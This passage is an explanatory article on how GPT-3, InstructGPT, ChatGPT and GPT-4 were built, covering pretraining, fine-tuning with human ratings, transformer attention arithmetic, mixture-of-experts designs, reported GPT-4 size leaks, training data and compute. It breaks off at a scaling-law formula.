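# GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 compared: how they were built and how human ratings shaped them

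## The systems and the stages of their training

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are language models that OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, released between 2020 and 2023. A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. OpenAI made all three by training a large neural network to predict text. It released GPT-3 after this stage, but trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 further on people's judgements of their answers. InstructGPT, which came between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, is a version of GPT-3 with this further training. OpenAI published a detailed description of how it made InstructGPT and then reused the method for ChatGPT, so much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's training comes from that description.

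### One prompt, from base model to assistant

The text that a user gives a language model is called the prompt, for example "Write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece." Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most of the words in this prompt are common enough to be single tokens. The maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once is its context window, which is 2,048 tokens for GPT-3.

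Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "travels back in time to ancient", it might give "Greece" 40 per cent, "Egypt" 20 per cent and "bicycle" almost zero (the figures are invented). The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Generating a 300-token story takes 300 rounds. The request and the answer form one continuous text, and nothing in the procedure itself separates them.

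The network is a transformer, a design in which each position in the text draws information from others through an operation called attention. (GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".) Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program runs through an enormous body of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Popular accounts sometimes confuse the parameters with the training text. For example, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) describes GPT-3 as "trained on an astonishing 175 billion parameters".

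Pretraining produces a base model, such as GPT-3, which may not do what a prompt asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows two models' responses to a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog. GPT-3 produced more prompts, each asking for another short story, while InstructGPT wrote the beginning of a story about the frog.

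GPT-3's response is a reasonable prediction of text, because a line like this could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where the most likely continuation is another exercise. The problem is the training objective, which Ouyang and colleagues call "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

A user can get the story out of a base model without changing its parameters. The user writes a few requests, each followed by a finished story, and ends with the frog request, so that the most likely continuation is another story. This is called few-shot prompting, and it was the main subject of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Brown, Mann and colleagues typically put between 10 and 100 solved examples before each test question, since that is how many fit in the context window.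 They also tested GPT-3 with one example and with only an instruction. Few-shot prompting requires the user to write the examples, which take up part of the context window, and it made up only part of the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. When OpenAI's labellers, the people it paid to write and rate answers, compared the 175-billion-parameter versions of both models, they preferred InstructGPT's responses to plain GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71 per cent of the time.

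Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, more select set of examples. Brown and colleagues left it out because they wanted to know how much a model could do without training for the particular task, but they suggested it for later work. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps.

In the frog example, a labeller first writes a good frog story by hand, and training raises the probability of that story's tokens after the prompt. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it teaches the model by imitation. The fine-tuned model then produces several frog stories, and a labeller ranks them. From many such rankings, a separate network called the reward model learns to give any answer a single score meant to predict which answer labellers would prefer. In the last step, the language model produces another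 frog story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training on a reward that comes from human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Post-training refers to everything after pretraining, including SFT and RLHF.

The prompts that OpenAI used were mostly in English. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, but the labellers may well never have seen a prompt about a frog, let alone one in French. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT nonetheless "sometimes" followed instructions in other languages, and they took this as a sign that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions beyond the cases it had trained on. The single example of a French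 prompt about a frog does not show how often this happens.

In ChatGPT the frog prompt becomes a turn in a conversation. The user can read the story and reply that the frog should meet Socrates, and the model takes the earlier turns into account. OpenAI (2022) announced the system in a blog post and explained that human trainers had written whole conversations for it, playing both the user and the assistant. The post also compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question with a false premise, that Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus came and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT first noted that Columbus died in 1506, then played along with the premise. OpenAI picked this example for a launch announcement, so it is better evidence of what the company intended than of how ChatGPT usually performed. With GPT-4, the user could add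 a picture of the frog to the request, though the model's output was still only text.

### The order of release

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. InstructGPT followed in early 2022, ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

| System | Starting model | Disclosed size | Input | Post-training | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | None; pretrained from scratch | 175 billion parameters | Text | None | Full paper, Brown and colleagues |
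| InstructGPT (early 2022) | GPT-3 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | Text | SFT, then RLHF | Full paper, Ouyang and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | A GPT-3.5 model | None | Text | SFT on conversations, then RLHF | Launch post, OpenAI |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Its own base model | None | Text and images | RLHF | Technical report, OpenAI |

OpenAI did not build these four systems by repeatedly improving one model. ChatGPT does not descend from InstructGPT, and OpenAI calls the two siblings. ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then reused InstructGPT's training method and its data, which it converted into dialogue. GPT-4 began with a separate pretraining run.

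The sizes in the table are a weaker guide to quality than one might expect. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the full GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many. They were judging the kind of request that customers typed into OpenAI's own test page, where following the instruction matters a great deal, so their preference does not mean that the small model knew as much as GPT-3.

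### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has disclosed less about its later systems. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues list the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and describe the training text. They also report tests on which the model did badly and discuss the possibility that some test questions appeared in the training text. The InstructGPT paper gives similar detail on its three steps, the number of prompts used in each and how the labellers were selected. OpenAI never released the parameters of either model, so outsiders could not examine the models directly, but a competent team could follow both papers and build something comparable.

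OpenAI described ChatGPT's training only in the launch post, in a few short paragraphs. It states there that it used the methods of InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The post does not give the model's size, identify which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI started from, or give the number of trainers, conversations or rankings, and it includes no test results. More specific claims about how OpenAI trained the ChatGPT of 2022 are therefore either inferences from the InstructGPT paper, which are often good, or hearsay.

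The document OpenAI released with GPT-4 is much longer but less informative about how OpenAI built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer, that OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token using public data and data licensed from other companies, and that RLHF followed. The report withholds the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those reasons against the scientific value of openness. The report includes many test results, which show a good deal of what GPT-4 could do but offer very little explanation for its abilities. Any parameter count for GPT-4 in the press comes from a source other than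 this report.

This unevenness limits which comparisons can show what caused a difference between models. Ouyang and colleagues could compare GPT-3 with an InstructGPT of the same size and architecture, so a difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has no such control. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, labellers in a blind test preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of 5,214 user prompts, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that margin came from differences in the network, the training text or the post-training. The report does include a few comparisons between GPT-4's base model and the finished GPT-4, which are more useful than the headline scores for understanding what the ratings did.

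### The product and the models behind it

ChatGPT is the name of both a website and app and the model that OpenAI launched in 2022. The product has lasted years longer than that model. From here on, ChatGPT without a version means the 2022 system. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software, through its programming interface (API), see the current product's model under the name "chat-latest". According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, that name points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have, and OpenAI changed the model behind it in August, October and November 2026.

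On 23 November, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.2 in ordinary chat on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026), which describes it as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation. People on the Free and Go plans stayed on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, with no date for a change, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* noted. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) counted hundreds of posts asking OpenAI to keep it, many of them because of how its successor writes. Two people who say they "asked ChatGPT" may thus have used quite different models, even in the same week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show the same split in October, when paying users had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chat and a still more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, behind the Pro setting.

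OpenAI has withdrawn its models of 2020 to 2023 one after another. It scheduled the original GPT-3 models, sold under names such as davinci, and InstructGPT models such as text-davinci-001 to shut down on 4 January 2024. It offered davinci-002 as a replacement for the largest GPT-3. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and recorded that gpt-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 named after its launch date, had shut down on 26 March. The remaining model under the plain name gpt-4 and the last gpt-3.5-turbo, a relative of ChatGPT's first model, were due to shut down on 23 October.

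By 18 November none of these names remained on OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns, so the company very probably kept to its dates, and an ordinary customer can no longer use any of the four systems through the API. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also lists davinci-002 and the early versions of gpt-4 as retired. There may be exceptions, because OpenAI says that some developers can arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Without such an arrangement, researchers cannot check a published result about GPT-3 or the first GPT-4 by running the test again. The most closely related models still available are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

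## Designing the network

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, but is more than a hundred times larger. The largest InstructGPT model also has this design, and differs from GPT-3 only in the parameter values learned during training.

### One token's path through GPT-3

Before GPT-3 can predict the next token after "travels back in time to ancient", software cuts the text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program then repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample, so that "t" and "h" become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the". The 256 byte values, 50,000 joined units and a marker for the end of a document make a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

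GPT-3 reused this tokenizer from GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The tokenizer is a compromise between reading whole words and reading characters. It gives common words their own tokens and splits rare names into pieces, down to single bytes if necessary, so it can handle any text. The network receives only each token's number in the vocabulary, not its spelling.

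That number is the index of a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row for "ancient" is a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers learned during training. The software adds a second vector of the same length to represent the token's position, because attention compares vectors without regard to how far apart their tokens are in the text. GPT-3 has 2,048 of these position vectors, one for each position in its context window.

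The combined vector now goes through 96 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Both blocks compute a change and add it to the vector $x$ that came in:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

Norm stands for layer normalisation. It shifts and rescales the 12,288 numbers so that their average is zero and their spread is one, then applies a learned scale and offset. Without it, the numbers could grow or shrink from layer to layer until training broke down. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, the normalisation applies only to each block's input, so from the first layer to the last, the blocks change the running vector only by adding to it.

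#### Attention

Only attention moves information between positions. For every position, an attention head multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, each with 128 numbers in GPT-3. To update "ancient", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results). A high score means that the value from that position will count for a lot. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the whole operation in one formula:

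$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, here 128. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

In a small example with invented scores, which uses only the last three tokens, "time", "to" and "ancient", the query of "ancient" has dot products of 22.6, 0 and 11.3 with their keys. Dividing by the square root of 128, about 11.3, gives 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 67, 9 and 24 per cent. The head's output for "ancient" is then 67 per cent of the value from "time", 9 per cent of that from "to" and 24 per cent of its own. Without the division, "time" would get more than 99.99 per cent. Long keys tend to produce large dot products, which can lead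 to weights this extreme. Such weights barely change when the parameters change slightly, which makes training hard.

In GPT-3, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The usual way to enforce this is a mask, described in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The original transformer was a translation system with one half for reading the source sentence and another for writing the translation. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the writing half had this mask so that only earlier words could help predict the next. GPT-3 consists of the writing half alone.

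The mask prevents each position from using the token it must predict, so the model can train on 2,048 predictions in a single pass over a 2,048-token text. It also saves computation when the model generates text, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The software can store the keys and values of the text so far and compute new ones only for the latest token.

Each layer has 96 heads, each with its own matrices, so one head can give most weight to the previous word while another gives it to a name several sentences back. Each head outputs 128 numbers, and joining the 96 outputs end to end makes a vector of 12,288 numbers again. Another learned matrix mixes the heads' outputs, and the block then adds the result to the running vector.

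Brown and colleagues report one change to GPT-2's architecture, which limits the positions some attention heads can draw on. GPT-3 alternates layers of dense attention, where a position can draw on everything before it, with layers of locally banded sparse attention, where it can draw only on a stretch of nearby tokens. Information from further back can still arrive through the dense layers. With a band of 128 tokens, the width OpenAI later used in another model, a head in a sparse layer would compute about 254,000 attention scores for a full window instead of 2.1 million.

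#### From the last layer to a word

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it to 49,152 numbers, four times the layer width, and applies a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero. A second matrix then narrows the vector back to 12,288 numbers. Without the function between them, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the extra width would add nothing.

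After the 96th layer and a final normalisation, the software takes the dot product of the vector at "ancient" with every row of the embedding matrix, the same table it used at the start. This gives 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

The software then picks a token. Most programs let the user set a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. If "Greece" has a probability of 40 per cent and "Egypt" 20 per cent at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes "Greece" four times as likely as "Egypt" instead of twice. Close to zero, the software picks "Greece" practically every time. In their standard tests, Brown and colleagues used two other methods instead of random sampling. For multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the listed answers. For free-form answers they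 used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations (four in their case) at every step instead of settling on one token.

### Where the 175 billion parameters are

Most of GPT-3's parameters are in the matrices of its 96 layers. With a layer width of $d$, the queries, keys and values of all heads together need three matrices of size $d \times d$, and the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs is another. That makes $4d^2$ parameters for attention. The two feed-forward matrices have $4d^2$ each. A layer therefore has about $12d^2$ parameters, the approximation that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study of how a model's size affects its performance. For GPT-3 this gives

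$$12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 173.9 \text{ billion}$$

The embedding matrix adds 50,257 × 12,288 parameters, or about 618 million, and the position vectors add another 25 million. The total is 174.6 billion, which OpenAI rounds to 175 billion. About 116 billion of these are in the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. That is twice the 58 billion in attention, which connects the positions.

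Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 350 billion operations. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing positions in a full 2,048-token window adds fewer than 5 billion, even if every layer is dense. So the banded layers saved OpenAI very little arithmetic at this length, though they would save much more with a longer window.

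### Why OpenAI chose this size and shape

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design so they could study the effect of size. Earlier work had found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% if neither data nor training time limits the model. Brown and colleagues thought that the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt might improve just as steadily. To test both ideas, they gave all eight models the same basic design and varied the size.

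| Model | Layers | Width | Heads × head size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 12 × 64 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 × 80 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 × 128 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 96 × 128 |

Larger models gained more from examples. In one test, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples, the smallest model's accuracy dropped by almost 20 per cent, while the largest model's rose from 76 to 86 per cent. The second-largest model has 13 billion parameters and the largest has 175 billion, so the series gives little information about sizes in between.

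Embeddings distort size comparisons involving small models. They hold about a third of the parameters in the 125-million-parameter model but less than half a per cent in GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues therefore excluded them when measuring size, and models of different depths then followed a single trend.

Brown and colleagues chose GPT-3's exact dimensions, 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so that the work would divide efficiently among the processors. They were free to do this because Kaplan and colleagues had found that a network's shape has little effect on its loss when the number of parameters stays fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only extreme shapes, such as a single layer, did clearly worse. The models in that study had at most about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, so OpenAI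 was extrapolating when it applied the result to a network over a hundred times larger. The finding also concerns average loss, and two models with the same loss may still differ on particular tasks.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about GPT-4

OpenAI confirmed little about GPT-4's design beyond its inputs and outputs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls the model "Transformer-style", a term broad enough to include large changes inside the layers. At launch OpenAI offered a context window of 8,192 tokens, four times GPT-3's, and gave some customers a version with 32,768.

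A GPT-4 prompt can mix images and text in any order. A transformer can process images if another network first turns them into vectors that attention can use alongside the vectors for words, but OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 processes images. OpenAI's main example is a three-panel joke photograph of a phone adapter that appears to plug a bulky old monitor connector into a smartphone. When asked what was funny about it, GPT-4 described each panel and explained that the humour comes from the mismatch between the connector and the phone. The first public version of GPT-4 accepted only text, and OpenAI released image input later.

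OpenAI ran the exams on GPT-4 both with and without images, which gives some idea of how much the images contributed. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with images and 157 without. On the bar exam it scored 298 out of 400 both times, and on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, it scored slightly lower with images (30 out of 150) than without (36). Image input therefore accounts for very little of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on these exams. The exams consist mostly of text, so they are a poor test of how well the model interprets pictures.

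### How a mixture of experts works

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Brown and colleagues called it ten times larger than any earlier "non-sparse" language model, a comparison that excludes models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The usual way to build a sparse model is as a mixture of experts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the idea was nearly 30 years old by then, and Google had already used it in a language model called Switch Transformer.

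OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the best public account of how the company uses the mixture-of-experts method. It describes two models whose parameters OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, so outsiders can check the description against the models. The larger model has 36 layers. Every token passes through the attention block in each layer, much as in GPT-3, but each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one.

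When the vector for "ancient" reaches this part of a layer, a small learned matrix called the router computes 128 scores from it, one for each expert. The software keeps the four highest scores and uses softmax to turn them into weights. If the four scores were 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. Only the four corresponding experts process the vector, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results. The next layer has its own router and its own experts.

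OpenAI reports that the model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 114.7 billion are in the feed-forward part. Four of the 128 experts hold about 3.6 billion of those. With the attention blocks and the output matrix, the model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, or 4.4 per cent of the total. This reduces computation and the amount of data the processor must read for a single token, but all the experts still have to be in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token. OpenAI stored the expert parameters at about four bits each so that the whole model would fit on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

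The experts in gpt-oss are parts of a single network, not separate models, and nothing in the design assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry. The router learns during training which experts to use. If it sends most tokens to a few of them, the others can get too little training to become useful. Designers often add a penalty for uneven use to prevent this.

OpenAI writes that the gpt-oss models "build upon the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures", and the designs are very similar. Like GPT-3, the gpt-oss models alternate banded and dense attention, normalise before each block and use byte-pair encoding. Most of the differences make long texts easier to handle or reduce the computing resources they need.

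| | GPT-3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 36 |
| Width | 12,288 | 2,880 |
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Parameters used per token | All | 5.1 billion |
| Query heads per layer | 96 | 64 |
| Key and value heads per layer | 96 | 8 |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | 201,088 tokens |

In gpt-oss, eight query heads share one set of keys and values. This and the smaller dimensions reduce the amount stored for each token of context from about 2.4 million numbers in GPT-3 to about 37,000. The newer models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. This replaces GPT-3's table of position vectors. In GPT-3, the softmax in attention makes each head's weights add up to one, even when no position is relevant. OpenAI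 added a learned term to the denominator in gpt-oss, so the weights can add up to less than one and a head can contribute almost nothing.

### The reports about GPT-4's size

Most people who cite a size for GPT-4 say it has 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of experts. The figure comes from a few 2023 reports, none of which names a source inside OpenAI.

An earlier, lower figure appeared ten days after GPT-4's launch, when Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) said in one unattributed sentence that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The reporter, Reed Albergotti, had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, but he would not comment on the number's source or accuracy when The Decoder asked.

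On 20 June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, who worked at Meta and co-founded the machine learning software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing the information privately. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed* said his reply reaffirmed the leak, and that Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI for Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at the same thing a day earlier. Parakhin's hint is stronger evidence than Chintala's reply, because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner. If Chintala had heard the same rumour as Hotz, his agreement shows only that the rumour was widespread.

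Patel and Wong (2023) published the most detailed account on 10 July, in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry. They cited "many sources" without naming them. Their detailed figures were for paying subscribers but soon leaked. According to The Decoder's summary of them, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers, and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. The summary also describes a separate vision network similar to the one in Flamingo, a model from Google's DeepMind that lets text positions draw on vectors computed from an image.

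Hotz's total is close to this one, since eight experts of 220 billion parameters and sixteen of 111 billion both come to just under 1.8 trillion, but the two accounts differ on the number of experts. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, so Hotz may have heard a garbled version of the same design, and the accounts would then not be independent. If the later figures are right, GPT-4 has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only about twice as many feed-forward parameters for each token. That would fit with The Decoder's summary, which says GPT-4 costs three times as much to run as GPT-3.

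Patel and Wong also argued, without relying on their sources, that GPT-4 had to be sparse. To write a token, a dense model has to read all its parameters from memory. With a trillion parameters of two bytes each, writing 33 tokens per second (enough for a fast reader) would mean reading about 67 terabytes per second. They calculated that even eight of Nvidia's H100 processors could not do this. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips for 6 US cents per 1,000 tokens.

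This is a good argument that a model with over a trillion parameters would have to be sparse, but it depends on the assumption that GPT-4 is that large. By the same analysis's estimate, eight H100s could serve a dense model with around 300 billion feed-forward parameters, so GPT-4's speed and price would also fit a much smaller dense network. The claims from unnamed sources are the only evidence that rules out such a network.

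In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many observers took this to be GPT-4, though Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) said only that it might be. Nvidia sells OpenAI its processors and could well know the real figure. But the number had already been public for eight months, and Nvidia could equally have chosen it as a realistic example for demonstrating its hardware.

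By the end of that year, other estimates were routinely using the figure as an input. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) gives GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters without citing a source. From prices and speeds, he estimates that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor, is about an eighth as large, or 200 billion parameters, and warns that this could easily be off by a factor of two. His estimate cannot confirm the 1.8 trillion figure because it starts from that number.

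OpenAI does not appear to have officially confirmed GPT-4's design in 2025 or 2026. The gpt-oss models show that the company was building mixtures of experts by August 2025, which makes it slightly more likely that it had done so earlier. But they don't establish how a model from 2023 was designed, and their 128 small experts per layer are very different from the 16 huge ones in the leaked account. GPT-4 was likely a mixture of experts, since people close to the industry agree that it was and a dense model of that size would be expensive to run. The total of 1.8 trillion parameters is plausible but unverified, and the number of layers and experts comes from a single leaked report.

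## Training on text

Before pretraining, a network's parameters are random numbers, and it gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. Pretraining changes those numbers until the network predicts text well.

### The next-token loss

For a single token, the loss (the measure of how badly a network predicts) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a training text contains "to ancient Greece." and the network, reading from the left, gives "ancient" a probability of 5 per cent, "Greece" 40 per cent and the full stop 90 per cent (all invented). The three losses are 3.00, 0.92 and 0.11, and their average is 1.34. For a text of $T$ tokens the formula is

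$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A network that spread its probability evenly over GPT-3's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of zero would require certainty about every next token, which is impossible because people could have continued most texts in more than one way.

Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity by raising $e$ to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.34 gives a perplexity of 3.8, which means the network was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.8 equally likely tokens. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, against 35.8 for GPT-2. They used this collection because it is older than the modern web and so was not in their training text.

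The loss also determines how the parameters change. If the network gave "Greece" a probability of 40 per cent and "Egypt" 20 per cent, and "Greece" comes next, the score of "Greece" should rise and that of "Egypt" should fall. The loss falls fastest when the rise is proportional to the missing 0.6 and the fall to 0.2. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to compute how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Tokens that the network already predicts with near certainty cause almost no change.

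GPT-3 received one such update for every 3.2 million tokens, averaged over all of them. At that rate, 300 billion tokens give about 94,000 updates, but the true number is somewhat higher because OpenAI began with batches of only 32,000 tokens and gradually enlarged them. The size of each step, called the learning rate, rose over the first 375 million tokens and then fell slowly to a tenth of its peak. Large steps make fast progress early on, but the loss only reaches its lowest values once the steps are small.

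### GPT-3's training text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI downloaded 41 monthly portions covering 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 terabytes of compressed text. Much of it was poor quality, so Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell raw Common Crawl pages from text they considered good, such as Wikipedia, books and WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. The classifier gave each page a score $s$ between 0 and 1.

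Brown and colleagues kept each page with probability $(2-s)^{-9}$, where $s$ was its score, rather than keeping every page above a threshold. A page with a score of 1 always stayed in, one with 0.9 had a 42 per cent chance, one with 0.5 had less than 3 per cent, and one with 0 had 1 chance in 512. The randomness let in a few pages unlike anything in the reference collections. Filtering left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent of the original size. They report that it lowered the loss on a range of other texts, though the rule still favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit that made up WebText.

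OpenAI next removed near-duplicates, which waste training time and encourage the network to memorise. They can also make a model look better than it is if one copy is in the training text and another is in the text set aside for measuring the loss. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so OpenAI used MinHash, which reduces each document to a few numbers. These are chosen so that documents with similar content are likely to share some of them, and only documents with matching numbers need a closer look. Removing near-duplicates shrank the data by about 10 per cent on average.

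OpenAI then added four curated sources and decided how often to draw on each.

| Source | Share of training | Passes over the source | Size in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2, an enlarged WebText | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

Common Crawl makes up 82 per cent of the 499 billion tokens but only 60 per cent of what GPT-3 trained on. Sixty per cent of 300 billion is 180 billion, so GPT-3 went through less than half of the 410 billion tokens available. It went through Wikipedia more than three times, which gave a sentence there almost eight times as much weight as one from Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted a little memorisation of the better sources as the price. (The published figures do not fit together perfectly. The shares add up to 101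 per cent, and WebText2's 22 per cent would mean about 3.5 passes, not 2.9.)

About 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Brown and colleagues describe the Books1 and Books2 datasets only as "two internet-based books corpora" and do not say which books they contain.

### The amount of computation

Backpropagation takes about four arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, on top of the two for running the token through the network, so training costs roughly six:

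$$6 \times 175 \text{ billion} \times 300 \text{ billion} \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

OpenAI's own figure is $3.14 \times 10^{23}$, based on a slightly more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. It leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, which add less than 10 per cent. The paper also gives the total as about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at $10^{15}$ operations per second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so such a machine would need about ten years. OpenAI used many Nvidia V100 processors in parallel, on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

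Brown and colleagues used the same method to estimate that training T5-11B, the largest version of a 2019 Google model, took 382 petaflop/s-days of compute. GPT-3 took nearly ten times as much.

### Scaling laws and Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. OpenAI made this choice with the help of scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that relate the loss to the size of the network, the amount of text or the total computation. These formulas are usually power laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

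$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$$

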